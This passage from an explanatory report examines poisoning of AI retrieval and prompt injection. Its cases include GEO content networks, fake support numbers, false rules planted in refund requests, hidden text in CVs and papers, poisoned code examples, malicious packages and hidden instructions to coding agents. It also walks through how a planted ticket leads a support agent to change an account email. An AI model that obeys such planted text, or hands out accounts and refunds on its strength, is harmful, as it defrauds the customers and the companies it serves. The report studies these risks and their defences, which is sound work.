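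The subject made a large difference. Once the planted text had reached them, the systems named a fake roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but a fake cryptocurrency in at most 30%. All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so current products may do better. The researchers did not attack commercial products, because that would have meant publishing false text on the live web, but they did count the products' citations. In Google's Gemini Deep Research, 12.1% of citations pointed to sites with user-written content, compared with 0.4% in OpenAI's Deep Research. By this measure, Google's product is much more exposed to planted posts.

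### Networks that publish for chatbots

In March 2026 a consumer-rights programme on Chinese state television showed a GEO service getting major AI assistants to recommend a product that did not exist. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated the trade behind such services. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial vendor, noted which accounts published them, and searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients in the same way. This led them to 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms. They estimate that the 1,985 they analysed had published about 466,000 promotional articles.

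The accounts often pose as news outlets or experts, but on Bilibili, the platform studied most closely, the median account has nine followers. Very few people read these articles directly. Most of the clients sell ordinary things such as skincare, health products and bicycles. An article may even be accurate and deceive only by appearing independent.

The researchers then asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Baidu's Wenxin, the buyers' questions that these articles target. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. Counting every page that names the client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. When asked to rank road bikes, Wenxin twice described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens", with a client of the network as king. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, named an established rival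 as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

In a second set of questions, the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brand in the category in 68%. Nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these clients without the articles, so the 52% figure doesn't show that the vendors succeeded. Tang and colleagues claim only an association. They also found that clients with more articles did not appear more often, although with 14 clients they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

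Researchers also disagree about why chatbots repeat Russian propaganda. Some fear "LLM grooming", in which a network of sites publishes masses of text for chatbots to pick up rather than for people to read. Wired reported in October 2025 that chatbots were repeating sanctioned Russian propaganda, and Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov cite its report as evidence that manipulation of AI search is already under way. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), whom Tang and colleagues cite, attribute chatbots' references to Kremlin disinformation to information gaps. On this view, a chatbot repeats a bad source when little else exists on the question, whether or not anyone was targeting chatbots.

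The experiments give the second explanation some support. In Luo and Chen's experiments, the models mostly rejected fake phones and computers, where they had information about the real brands, but accepted fake restaurants. Adding many correct passages also weakened the attacks in the benchmark of 13 poisoning methods described earlier. If gaps are the main cause, a propaganda network has little effect on answers about well-covered news and a much larger effect on answers to obscure questions.

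But a gap does not rule out manipulation, because an attacker can look for gaps and fill them, such as the one around returns, where the shop has only a single help page. The dispute matters more for the remedy. Publishing good information helps when nobody has exploited the gap yet, but a coordinated network can keep producing pages faster than an honest publisher can answer them.

### Fraudulent support numbers

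Customer-service numbers are a natural target because many companies make theirs hard to find. In 2025 Alex Rivlin, a business owner, wanted to book a shuttle for a Royal Caribbean cruise. He couldn't find a number in the company's app and called one that Google's AI Overviews gave him. An impostor answered. Rivlin gave his credit card details and later found $768 in fraudulent charges, according to *Alex Rivlin* in the AI Incident Database.

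Reporters found that Google and ChatGPT listed the same number as the customer line for other cruise operators, including Disney and Princess, according to TechSpot's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers*. Google said it had removed the examples the Washington Post showed it. OpenAI said many of the pages behind ChatGPT's answer seemed to be gone, but that its information can take time to update afterwards, according to a Washington Post article kept by the AI Incident Database.

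Aurascape, a security company, traced fake airline phone numbers to hacked government and university sites, blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. One assistant gave a scam call centre's number as the official Emirates reservations line. Aurascape has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells protection for AI systems, but the cruise case shows that customers do lose money this way.

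Gizmodo notes that scammers planted fake phone numbers in ordinary search results for years before AI answers existed. An AI answer can now present such a number as official, whereas a list of results shows the caller an unfamiliar web address beside it.

A wrong phone number in an AI answer does not prove that anyone planted it. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* reports a test of 178 questions about companies' numbers on seven AI products. Seer is a marketing agency and the 36% is a headline figure, but ordinary errors are clearly common. The Indian delivery company Swiggy says it has no customer helpline, yet Tech Edition (2025) found that Google's AI Mode listed three numbers for it. One was a real Swiggy line for signing up business partners, which AI Mode had described wrongly. The other two were not in any official directory.

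The caller is the only gate, in the sense used for the shop. A careful caller would compare the number with the one on the company's own website. Rivlin tried the company's app first, and he used the AI answer because that had failed.

### When an answer is a commitment

A company can also be held responsible for an answer its AI system gives. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for a wrong statement that its chatbot had made to a customer, though no poisoning was involved. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. As Consumer NZ recounts, the tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and rejected it. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether a static page or a chatbot supplies it.

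This was one ruling by a small-claims tribunal, and courts elsewhere may decide differently. A company whose chatbot repeated a stranger's planted lie might argue that it was a victim too. The tribunal's reasoning gives that argument little support, because the tribunal based its decision on who published the statement, not on how the error got in. The company would also have chosen which sources its chatbot retrieves.

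For the shop, the answer is therefore a privileged step in itself, because it can commit the shop to a returns policy that the ticket's author had no power to set. In the invented figures used earlier, 60 customers a month read that they have twelve months to return goods. If 20 of them do so after the real deadline and the shop has to refund $200 each, it loses $4,000 a month, even though the assistant has no payment tool. That is nearly seven times the loss in the drafting version and a third of the loss in the deciding version.

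### How risky a system that only answers can be

Sewani's claim fits some answers much better than others. An answer might be a restaurant tip, a drug dose or a legal citation that a lawyer copies into a court filing.

Restaurants are the easiest of the three to fake. In Luo and Chen's test, the models recommended an invented brand for 81.7% of dining questions, compared with 22.8% for phones and computers. But a diner who believes the answer only wastes an evening or finds no restaurant at the address. Most people would consider this low-risk even if the attack always worked.

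A wrong drug dose can kill, and although none of these experiments measured doses, some tested advice about supplements and other substances. Luo and Chen's models recommended fake dietary supplements 60.0% of the time. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov gave one research system 460 questions from people considering poorly tested substances, and 10% of the reports named a compound that the researchers had made up. They ran this test after moderators of a Reddit forum on supplements said that people were already trying such attacks there. A 10% success rate on health questions is far more worrying than 81.7% on restaurants, because the possible harms differ much more than the rates do.

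The harm also depends on whether the reader can catch a wrong answer. A pharmacist knows enough to notice an odd dose and can look it up in a reference book. A patient at home may have turned to the assistant because nobody else was available, in which case the same dose would go unchecked.

The harm from the court filing reaches people who never saw the answer. The lawyer signs the document, and the client may lose the case because of it. Courts have already penalised lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented without any attacker's involvement. An invented case is easy to catch because a search of a legal database will show that it does not exist. A poisoned page that misstates what a real case decided is more dangerous, because the case appears in the database and the lawyer has to read the judgment to find the error.

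The assistant has no tools in any of these examples. In the last two, a person takes the privileged step by prescribing the dose or signing the filing. Saying that the assistant "only answers" ignores what the reader does with the answer. A company that runs a general chatbot can't know what each reader will do next, but a hospital that gives its staff an assistant knows that they will use some of its answers to decide doses.

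## Decisions about accounts and people

The version of the shop's assistant that makes decisions returns a value such as "refund, $200" instead of text for a person to read, and the shop's payment software issues the refund. In other companies, ordinary software uses a model's output to reset a password, freeze a payment or put an applicant on an interview list.

The model in such a system may have no tools. A company that assesses its risk by listing the tools the model can call would then find none, even though each output moves money or decides somebody's application. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) makes a similar distinction for hiring. Text planted in a CV targets the evaluation itself, whereas other prompt injections mostly target an agent, code execution or the developer's instructions.

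### A false rule that applies to everyone

Suppose a customer asks to return an unused kettle four months after buying it. The planted ticket affects the decision as follows:

1. The system retrieves five passages about returns, including the help page (30 days) and the planted ticket (twelve months).
2. The model has to decide which limit applies, and it settles on twelve months.
3. It compares four months with twelve and returns "refund, $200".
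4. The payment software checks that the verdict is one of the permitted words and that the amount is no more than the purchase price. Then it pays.

The checks in step 4 are meant to catch garbled output, and "refund, $200" is an ordinary verdict, so they let it through. The model's only mistake was in step 2, and it applied the false rule correctly after that. The customer is honest and has never seen the ticket. The same error occurs whenever a customer's request retrieves the ticket, which is how a single ticket could produce 60 wrong refunds a month in the earlier figures.

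A planted rule can also make the shop wrongly refuse refunds. If the ticket claimed that the shop no longer takes back kitchen goods, the assistant would turn down customers who were entitled to one. A stranger earns nothing from this, but a competitor or someone with a grudge might still do it. The shop saves money on every wrong refusal, at least in the short run, so it has less reason to look for the cause.

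### When applicants write the text that the system judges

A customer can also put the false rule in the refund request itself, which the software has to show to the model for a decision. Suppose the customer with the kettle falsely adds that the shop waives the 30-day limit for members of its loyalty scheme. If the model accepts the claim, it returns "refund, $200", and the payment software pays as before.

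This text affects one decision, while the planted ticket affects many. But the request reaches the model every time, so the chance of retrieval in the formula for expected loss is 100%. Every customer who files a request would gain from a favourable verdict, so any of them has a motive to add such text. The customer also sees the result and can try different wording next time.

Customers do have the right to state some facts. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) classify planted text as an attack when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. If a task asks only for the buyer's account of what went wrong, a lie about damage is misinformation rather than an attack, and catching it takes independent evidence. But a buyer who states the refund policy is trying to decide something that only the seller or the platform can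 decide.

The Amazon team built 90 test cases on this idea, 31 of them disputes between buyers and sellers. In one, the platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in the evidence. Within each case, the researchers kept the harmful outcome the same and varied the argument for it. Averaged over all the cases and five models, text that contained only a request for the harmful outcome succeeded 15.0% of the time, compared with 21.2% for text that cited a false rule, such as a policy of adding repair costs to refunds.

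In every case, the user's request told the model which record or procedure to rely on. An assistant that has to work out which passage is the real policy would probably do worse. Newer models may do better, since the rates ranged from 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues also tested Progent, a defence that limits an agent to the tool calls its task seems to need. It lowered the average attack success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%. In the two models the team examined closely, it blocked 8 of 116 corrupted calls. The agent in the dispute was right to pay a refund and only the amount was wrong, so restricting which tools it could use rarely prevented the error. Another defence, which removes suspicious text before the model reads it, cut the success rate of direct requests to 2.4% but left that of false statements about the current facts at 12.1%.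 Rai's filter was also weak against false content.

### Hidden text in CVs

David C's example of the recruiter's system works like the refund request, because the candidate writes the document that the model scores. *ResumeShield* (2026) points out that a person may also inspect the CV. Candidates therefore hide the planted text, for example by making it white on a white page.

This happens in practice. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that software can extract but people can't see (*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, 2026). Their detector flagged 2,030, or about 1%. A manual check suggested that roughly one in seven of its flags was wrong.

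Over 90% of the flagged CVs had hidden lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, and contained no instruction. In the older of the two collections, the share of CVs with hidden text was 0.6% to 0.8% between 2019 and 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. The early cases were probably aimed at keyword searches, which employers used long before they had language models.

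Two general-purpose detectors of prompt injection flagged only 7% and 5% of a sample of these CVs, because a hidden list of skills reads like any other. The researchers did much better by comparing the page as it appears with the text that software extracts from it. This method detects only hidden text, so it misses a candidate who invents the same skills in plain view. The study also does not show that hidden text got anyone an interview, because the data contained no hiring decisions.

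Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured the effect on rankings by asking two models to rank ten candidates with invented CVs for an IT support job. When all ten were equally qualified, adding one sentence that called a candidate exceptionally well qualified moved that candidate up 4.2 places on average with DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 0.6 with GPT-4o-mini. An explicit instruction to treat the candidate as superior to all others raised GPT-4o-mini's figure to 2.4. With DeepSeek, the advantage shrank as more candidates used the trick, and nearly vanished once about 80% did.

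In another test, five candidates had ten years of experience and five had only five years. With DeepSeek, the explicit instruction moved a weaker candidate up 6.5 places on average. Only four other candidates were equally weak, so the candidate must have passed at least two or three stronger ones on average. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which seems too mild for this result. But real CVs differ in many more ways than years of experience, and neither model is a leading one today.

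### Hidden text in papers under review

Researchers have also hidden instructions in their manuscripts to try to influence peer reviewers who use AI. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists at least ten papers with a hidden instruction to write a positive review, and three with a detailed outline of the strengths to praise.

Studies seem to disagree on whether hidden prompts in papers can sway AI reviewers. Keuper's *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) analysed 1,000 AI-written reviews of papers from ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, and found that very simple hidden prompts could raise acceptance to 100%. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a hidden prompt raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35, to 7.21. *Publish to Perish* (2025) took a prompt that authors had really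 used, tested it on two papers, and could not show that it had any effect.

The way AI reviewers behave without an attack explains much of the disagreement. Many of Keuper's models accepted more than 95% of papers without one, so a prompt that brings them to 100% adds less than five percentage points. The two papers in *Publish to Perish* had average ratings of 8.3 and 8 before anyone added a prompt. For a system that makes decisions, an attack success rate means little unless one also knows how often the system makes the same decision without an attack. A small rise in the rating can still matter, mainly for papers just below the cutoff.

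The organisers of ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, ran a cleaner test to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling a model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a human reviewer would almost never use both by chance. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models included the phrases over 80% of the time.

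This is far above the success rates that developers report for injection attacks, probably because including a phrase looks harmless. The trials show that models will follow instructions in a document they are judging, but not that a model would change its verdict.

ICLR now treats hidden instructions to AI models as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026). This policy can deter authors only because the conference knows who they are and can punish them. An advertiser or customer can often open a new account after being punished. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports finding hidden web text meant to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements, the first such case it had observed.

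*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) treats grant applications as the same kind of risk, because applicants control what they submit. Little published research seems to cover attacks through insurance claims or credit files, where applicants often have more money at stake.

### Account takeovers through a support assistant

In spring 2026, attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts, including one that had belonged to the Obama White House. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the method. The attacker connected through a server near the victim's home town, requested a password reset and asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker used it to set a new password.

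The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that Meta put the number of accounts affected between 17 April and 31 May at 20,225. Meta calls this an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the accounts' real owners.

The attackers who took over the Instagram accounts typed their requests straight into Meta's AI chatbot, so the case did not involve poisoned retrieval. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, attributes the takeovers to a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. The letter says the AI tool "functioned as intended". That explanation is convenient for Meta. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* relays a different one, in which the assistant was a confused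 deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

In both explanations, the missing safeguard is a fixed check outside the model. Without that check, the source of the persuasive text makes little difference. If the assistant retrieved a planted ticket with a false rule about who may change an email address and treated its rule as true, the ticket could lead to the same reset as a message in the chat.

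There seem to be no public reports of planted retrieved text making a support tool give away a real account or refund. Attackers may not bother to plant text while simply asking works. Companies may also fail to recognise such losses.

### Why wrong decisions go unnoticed

A wrong refund leaves the same records at the shop as a correct one: a request, a verdict and a payment. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures can reveal them. A system that only returns verdicts gives no such warning, because when a customer's false waiver fails, the log shows only a refused refund, which is routine for the shop.

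The loss also tends to fall on someone who can't see what happened. A candidate who moves up a ranking pushes others down. If an employer interviews the top three, the candidate who drops to fourth gets the usual rejection letter and can't see the CV that overtook hers.

Instagram users could at least tell that they had lost their accounts. Even so, Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) to users is dated 12 June, eight weeks after the takeovers began. Some victims told reporters they could not reach a human through the normal support channels.

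Wrong refusals are even harder to detect than wrong approvals. Too many refunds will eventually show up in the shop's accounts, but a wrongly refused customer costs the shop nothing that month. An employer never finds out how a rejected candidate would have done in the job. Some refused customers will complain, but staff will probably apologise, pay the refund and blame an AI mistake without searching the index for a planted ticket. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent attacks that got somebody a benefit, such as a refund or a job.

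### Human reviewers

Having a person make the final decision, which companies often cite as a safeguard, helps only if that person rejects the model's recommendation when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence that automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, also occurs with AI systems. The size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether the person is accountable for the result.

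Some measured effects of AI recommendations on people's decisions are large. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people used recommendations from a racially biased AI to choose between job candidates. They picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, whereas people without the AI chose from each racial group equally. Staff who deferred to the shop's assistant that much would catch far fewer than the 95% of errors assumed for the drafting version.

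*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. When experts did tasks from their own work, the studies found a much weaker effect or none, so an experienced recruiter may do considerably better than the 90% suggests. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026) argues that recruiters are unlikely to notice a manipulated assessment because the AI sounds so confident, but its tests used models and three candidate profiles, with no recruiters.

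The ICML case does involve experts doing their own work. The planted phrases appeared in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed not to use AI. They submitted text containing two phrases that a stranger had picked at random, and evidently didn't notice or didn't mind. The 795 were about 1% of all reviews, and Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless use. The case therefore shows that some experts pass on planted text in a task for which they are personally responsible, but not how often reviewers defer to AI in general.

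Even an attentive reviewer can only correct the decisions that reach them. Suppose 200 people apply for a job and the model picks 20 for a recruiter to consider. The recruiter makes the final choice among those 20, but the model has already rejected the other 180. In an interview, the recruiter may well discover that one of the 20 lacks the skills listed in white text on their CV, but has no reason to open the CV ranked twenty-first, whose owner would otherwise have had that place.

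## Generated code built on retrieved text

In the coding version, a developer at the shop asks the assistant for code that connects the returns system to a delivery firm's system. The assistant retrieves the planted ticket and writes a function that accepts any item sold in the last 365 days. The developer adds the function to the shop's software.

A reply with the same mistake misleads one customer, who may not act on it, whereas the function applies the mistake to every return. If late returns cost the shop $4,000 a month, as in the answering version, and nobody notices for six months, the shop loses $24,000 from one request to the assistant.

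Deleting the ticket stops the answering version from retrieving it, but the function still contains the 365, and somebody may already have copied that function into the software that handles exchanges. Coding assistants often retrieve from a company's own code as well, so the next developer who asks for help with returns may get the function as an example, which now looks like a colleague's approved work and has no trace of the ticket.

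Code also runs with the permissions of whoever runs it. On a developer's laptop, it may be able to read saved passwords. On the build server, which assembles and tests the software, it may have access to the keys for publishing new versions. In production, it runs alongside the customer database. Code that applies a wrong returns policy makes little use of these permissions, but planted text can do more harm by leading the model to write a security hole or include a program the attacker wrote.

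### Flawed examples

Some coding systems retrieve sample functions similar to the one the developer wants. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when some of these samples have security flaws. The researchers used 12,053 functions from real projects, each in a flawed and a repaired version, and filled the retrieval collection with the repaired versions. When the attacker knew the request and added one matching flawed function, about 48% of the code written by Code Llama, an open model from 2023, was vulnerable. When the attacker had to guess the request and added flawed functions equal to a fifth of the collection, about 36% was vulnerable.

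Models also write insecure code without an attacker, so the attack accounts for only part of each figure. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) measured this baseline in *CodePoisonRAG*. They took 85 repaired functions, put a chosen flaw back into each, and added comments claiming that the code was safe. The system retrieved the planted function among its top three results for all 85 matching requests, and Code Llama reproduced the chosen flaw in 79 of the 85 tasks. When the researchers supplied the repaired functions instead, it still wrote that flaw in 25 tasks, so planting accounts for about 54 of the 79.

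The false comments had little effect, since Code Llama reproduced the flaw in 77 tasks without them. The model mostly copied how the example worked, so filtering for commands does not help here either.

The effect of the planted examples depended on the type of flaw. They raised the number of tasks with an SQL injection hole from 2 to 9 out of 10. For code that loads data objects from an untrusted source, the number rose only from 3 to 5. Gadey and colleagues suggest that models often replace this pattern with a safer one.

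In the same study, a defence called CodeGuarder, which retrieves security advice and adds it to the prompt, lowered the attack's success rate from 93% to 71% for Code Llama. For two other small open models, the rate fell from 80% to 60% and from 80% to 40%. Even with the defence, Code Llama wrote the flaw more than twice as often as it did with clean examples and no defence.

All of these requests were for code that did what the planted functions did. When the researchers gave the same system 50 security-related tasks they had not planned for, it retrieved a planted function in eight cases and reproduced a flaw in six. An attacker who can't predict what developers will ask for gains much less from each planted example. The three models had 9 to 16 billion parameters, and a leading model might copy fewer flaws.

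Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli (2025), in *RAG-Pull*, tried to get malicious code retrieved for requests it did not fit by adding invisible characters that change the embedding. When they altered only the stored code, the malicious part reached the model's output in 0% to 8% of cases, depending on the test. When they also altered the developer's request, the range was 9% to 98%. But an outsider can rarely alter a developer's request. The researchers imagine an attacker who runs a website that rewrites people's prompts.

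Retrieving more examples weakened this attack. In the Java test, with both sides altered, the rate fell from 84% when the model received one example to 9% when it received five. The planted code was a generic snippet that downloads and runs a program, and the model usually preferred an example that suited the task. Gadey and colleagues' planted functions did suit the task, which probably explains why they succeeded even alongside two others.

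More examples do not always help, though, because they reduce the influence of a flawed example only if they are sound. Lin and colleagues found that, with one of their two retrieval systems, models wrote 6.5% more vulnerabilities when given three examples than when given one.

Planted code need not even aim at a security flaw, and the attack in *DRAINCODE* (2026) instead raises the energy that the model uses.

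### Manuals that recommend a malicious package

Most software depends on packages, which are code that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where attackers can also publish. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) planted manuals that recommended a package of the attacker's choice in place of a popular one, for example "matplotlib_safe" for the charting library matplotlib. They counted an attempt as successful only if the generated code imported the recommended package.

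With "matplotlib_safe", the attack succeeded 67.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 25.8% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9.7% on GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse in the programming language Rust, where it imported one planted package 95.9% of the time. These models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones.

Names containing words such as "safe" or "v2" tended to work, while misspelled names did less well because models corrected them. Even "malware_seaborn" succeeded between 20% and 53% of the time on the six main target models. Ye and colleagues suggest that models have learned to avoid some packages already known to be malicious. Their results give this limited support, because the Rust package with the 95.9% rate was already known to be malicious.

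The planted manuals for matplotlib made up only 0.15% of the collection, but they supplied more than seven of the ten passages retrieved for questions about matplotlib. Dominating the results this way would take more work against a popular library on the open web than in a test collection, so the 0.15% figure makes the attack look easier than it would be there.

An attacker can also plant the manuals first and publish the malicious package only once models start recommending it. Until then, searching the registry would not reveal the attack. Ye and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind in 2025.

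### Packages that the model invents

A model can recommend a package that does not exist even if nobody has planted anything, an error called package hallucination. An attacker who learns which names models invent can register one and fill it with malware, a practice known as slopsquatting. An attacker who plants a manual chooses the package name and gets the model to use it, but in slopsquatting the name comes from the model, so removing planted manuals from the index has no effect on invented names.

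The newest figures are from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). Churilov had five leading 2026 models write 199,840 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were hallucinated, depending on the model, and these affected 2.2% to 3.4% of the generated pieces. Commercial models in 2024 were at about the same level, so two years of better models seem to have made little difference.

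All five models invented the same 104 package names. These are the most valuable to an attacker, who could reach users of all five models by registering one. An earlier version of the study counted 127, but 26 of those were correct import statements for packages registered under another name. At least 23 of the names that models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries removed. After Churilov's tests, somebody registered another suggested name and uploaded malware under it. The attacker may not have got the name from a model, but a developer who followed the model's suggestion would still have installed the malware.

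Checking that a package exists is an incomplete defence because it misses hallucinated names that someone has already registered. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a test of small models that run on a developer's own computer, half of the hallucinated names already existed on PyPI as low-quality or lookalike packages. Some of the 300 test prompts were bait, so the share in everyday use may differ.

Developers often give models retrieved manuals to reduce hallucinations, but this also lets attackers plant manuals for the model to retrieve. A list of approved packages would block both the package names that attackers plant and those that the model invents. Ye and colleagues worry that such lists would make software depend more heavily on a few popular packages, though a small software company can probably accept that.

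### Repository files and pages about errors

Many coding tools read a project's instructions on how to write its code from a file often called a rule file. The tool includes this file with each request, so an attacker who can change it doesn't need to get it into the search results, and the model is supposed to follow it. A developer can get a poisoned rule file by copying someone else's project or by accepting an outsider's change to the file. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, cite earlier experiments in which poisoned rule files hijacked AI coding editors up to 84% of the time.

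Their own study looked for real attacks on GitHub, a site where developers share code, by searching 142.7 million issues, proposed changes and comments for text that GitHub doesn't display but an AI agent receives. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one in 3.3 million items, and another four in README files, which introduce a project to its visitors. More than half of the 43 targeted the project's own agents for sorting issues, reviewing changes or running tests. About one in five named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project first.

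This rate is low, but it covers only hidden instructions. It doesn't include visible text, such as a flawed sample function or a manual for a malicious package, and nobody seems to know how common those are.

Developers also search the web when a program fails, and some coding tools do it for them. Everyone who gets a particular error sees the same message, so an attacker can predict much of what people will search for. Chang and colleagues showed that an attacker who can guess the question has most of what is needed to get planted text retrieved. Someone fixing an error also tends to judge the answer by whether the error goes away, and a malicious fix can pass that test. Ye and colleagues report that they misled two popular coding assistants, Cursor and Copilot, with planted reference material, but they give no success rates.

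### From a suggested line to production

Suppose a developer at the shop wants to print delivery labels. The assistant suggests importing "parcel_labels_safe", a package invented for this example, because a planted manual recommends it. The package prints labels but also sends any passwords and keys it can find to its author.

1. **Suggestion.** The line appears on the developer's screen. Nothing has run yet, and a developer who looks the package up might notice that it is a week old.
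2. **First run.** The program stops because the package is missing. The developer installs it and tries again, and the package can now read the passwords on the laptop.
3. **Review.** A colleague reads the change, in which the import is one line among 200. Rejecting it protects the shop's customers, but the laptop's passwords have already gone.
4. **Merge.** The line joins the shop's shared code, where other developers can copy it and the assistant can retrieve it.
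5. **Build.** The server installs the package and runs the tests. The labels print correctly, so the tests pass, and the package can read the server's publishing keys.
6. **Production.** The package runs on every order, next to the customers' names and addresses.

Many teams have the server build and test a change as soon as somebody proposes it, so that reviewers don't waste time on code that fails. By the time a reviewer spots the package and rejects it, the attacker already has the publishing keys. The same suggestion and the same careful reviewer now leave the shop with an attacker who can publish software in its name, instead of one compromised laptop. If the tests ran on a machine that held no keys, the reviewer could still reject the package before the attacker got them. A coding agent that runs its own code can do so without the developer even glancing at the suggestion.

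Each check is good at finding some faults and nearly useless against others:

| Check | The 365-day limit | A security hole | The malicious package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Finds it if they know the returns policy | Finds it if they know the weakness and read closely | Finds it if they look the package up |
| Code scanner | Misses it, because the code is secure | May find it, since this is its purpose | Misses it, because the malware is in another file |
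| Tests | Find it if somebody wrote them from the real policy | Usually miss it, because ordinary input works | Run it |

If the developer also asks the assistant to write the tests, the assistant may retrieve the same ticket and test that the function accepts returns for 365 days.

### What review and scanning miss

Companies check code more thoroughly than chat replies, and checking it takes less work because a reviewer reads the returns function once, while staff would have to read every reply. Teams also usually record who changed which line, so they can trace and reverse a bad change. If review and scanning worked well, the coding version could be safer than the version that answers customers.

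Security scanners can miss malicious generated code or underrate its severity. Stambolic and colleagues ran FindSecBugs, a Java scanner, on code in which the model had reproduced their malicious snippet word for word, and the scanner reported no security bug. Bandit, a Python scanner, detected the Python version but rated it low severity, although the snippet lets an attacker run any program on the machine. A team that blocks only code with high-severity warnings would let it through.

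Ye and colleagues ran Bandit and two code-quality checkers on code written from poisoned and clean manuals, and found no significant difference. This is expected because these tools examine the generated code, while the harmful part is in the package. Other tools compare packages with lists of known malware, but a new package is unlikely to be on a list.

Using a model as the reviewer also has problems. Gadey and colleagues had two models judge the same 85 pieces of generated code, and one found the target flaw in 80% of them while the other found it in all 85. They disagreed on 17 pieces, so one of them was wrong each time. When Ye and colleagues asked a model to detect their attack, it did better with the full prompt, including the retrieved manuals, than with only the finished code, which is all a human reviewer normally gets.

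An AI reviewer may also read text that outsiders wrote. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None succeeded after the researchers stripped out the hidden comments, which is a simple fix. They also found ten projects whose agents leave each other hidden notes recording approvals or skipped checks. The notes are plain text in public threads, so anyone who can comment could forge one.

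The experiments on planted code tested models and scanners, so there is less evidence about human reviewers. A case unrelated to AI gives some idea of what people can miss. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on many Linux systems, after noticing that logins had become about half a second slower. A trusted maintainer had hidden it in files that looked like test data, and the build process assembled it, so people reading the source code had little chance of seeing it.

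The shop's 365 is in plain sight, but a programmer who reviews the function may never have read the returns policy.

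## Actions taken through tools

Generated code does nothing until somebody runs it. But in the version of the shop's assistant that can take actions, the model's output is a request to send an email or change an account, and software carries it out immediately.

### From retrieved text to a tool call

An agent works in rounds. In each round, the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, a description of each tool and a record of everything that has happened so far. It replies with the name of a tool and the values to use, which programmers call arguments. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the record. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, a study of attacks on agents, write this as

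Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ∪ {(aₜ, oₜ)}

where Cₜ is the text the model receives in round t, aₜ is its tool call and oₜ is the result.

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent where her parcel is. Someone has planted a ticket with an instruction to change the email address on the account before discussing any delivery.

1. The agent calls a search tool, which returns the planted ticket along with four genuine passages about deliveries.
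2. The model follows the ticket and picks the tool that edits accounts.
3. It fills in two arguments: the customer's account number, which it has from the chat, and the new email address, which it has from the ticket.
4. The software connects to the customer database with a password that the shop stored when it set up the agent. The password is valid, so the database saves the change.

The person who planted the ticket didn't need to know the account number or password, because the agent and its software supplied both. The same ticket can work on the next customer who asks about a parcel.

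The search result also stays in the record, so the model receives the ticket again in every later round. Even so, Zhou and colleagues found that earlier attacks of this kind often stopped working as a task went on, while one they designed to last held up much better. An agent that saves notes for later sessions can also carry planted text beyond the task.

### A hijacked action or an altered value

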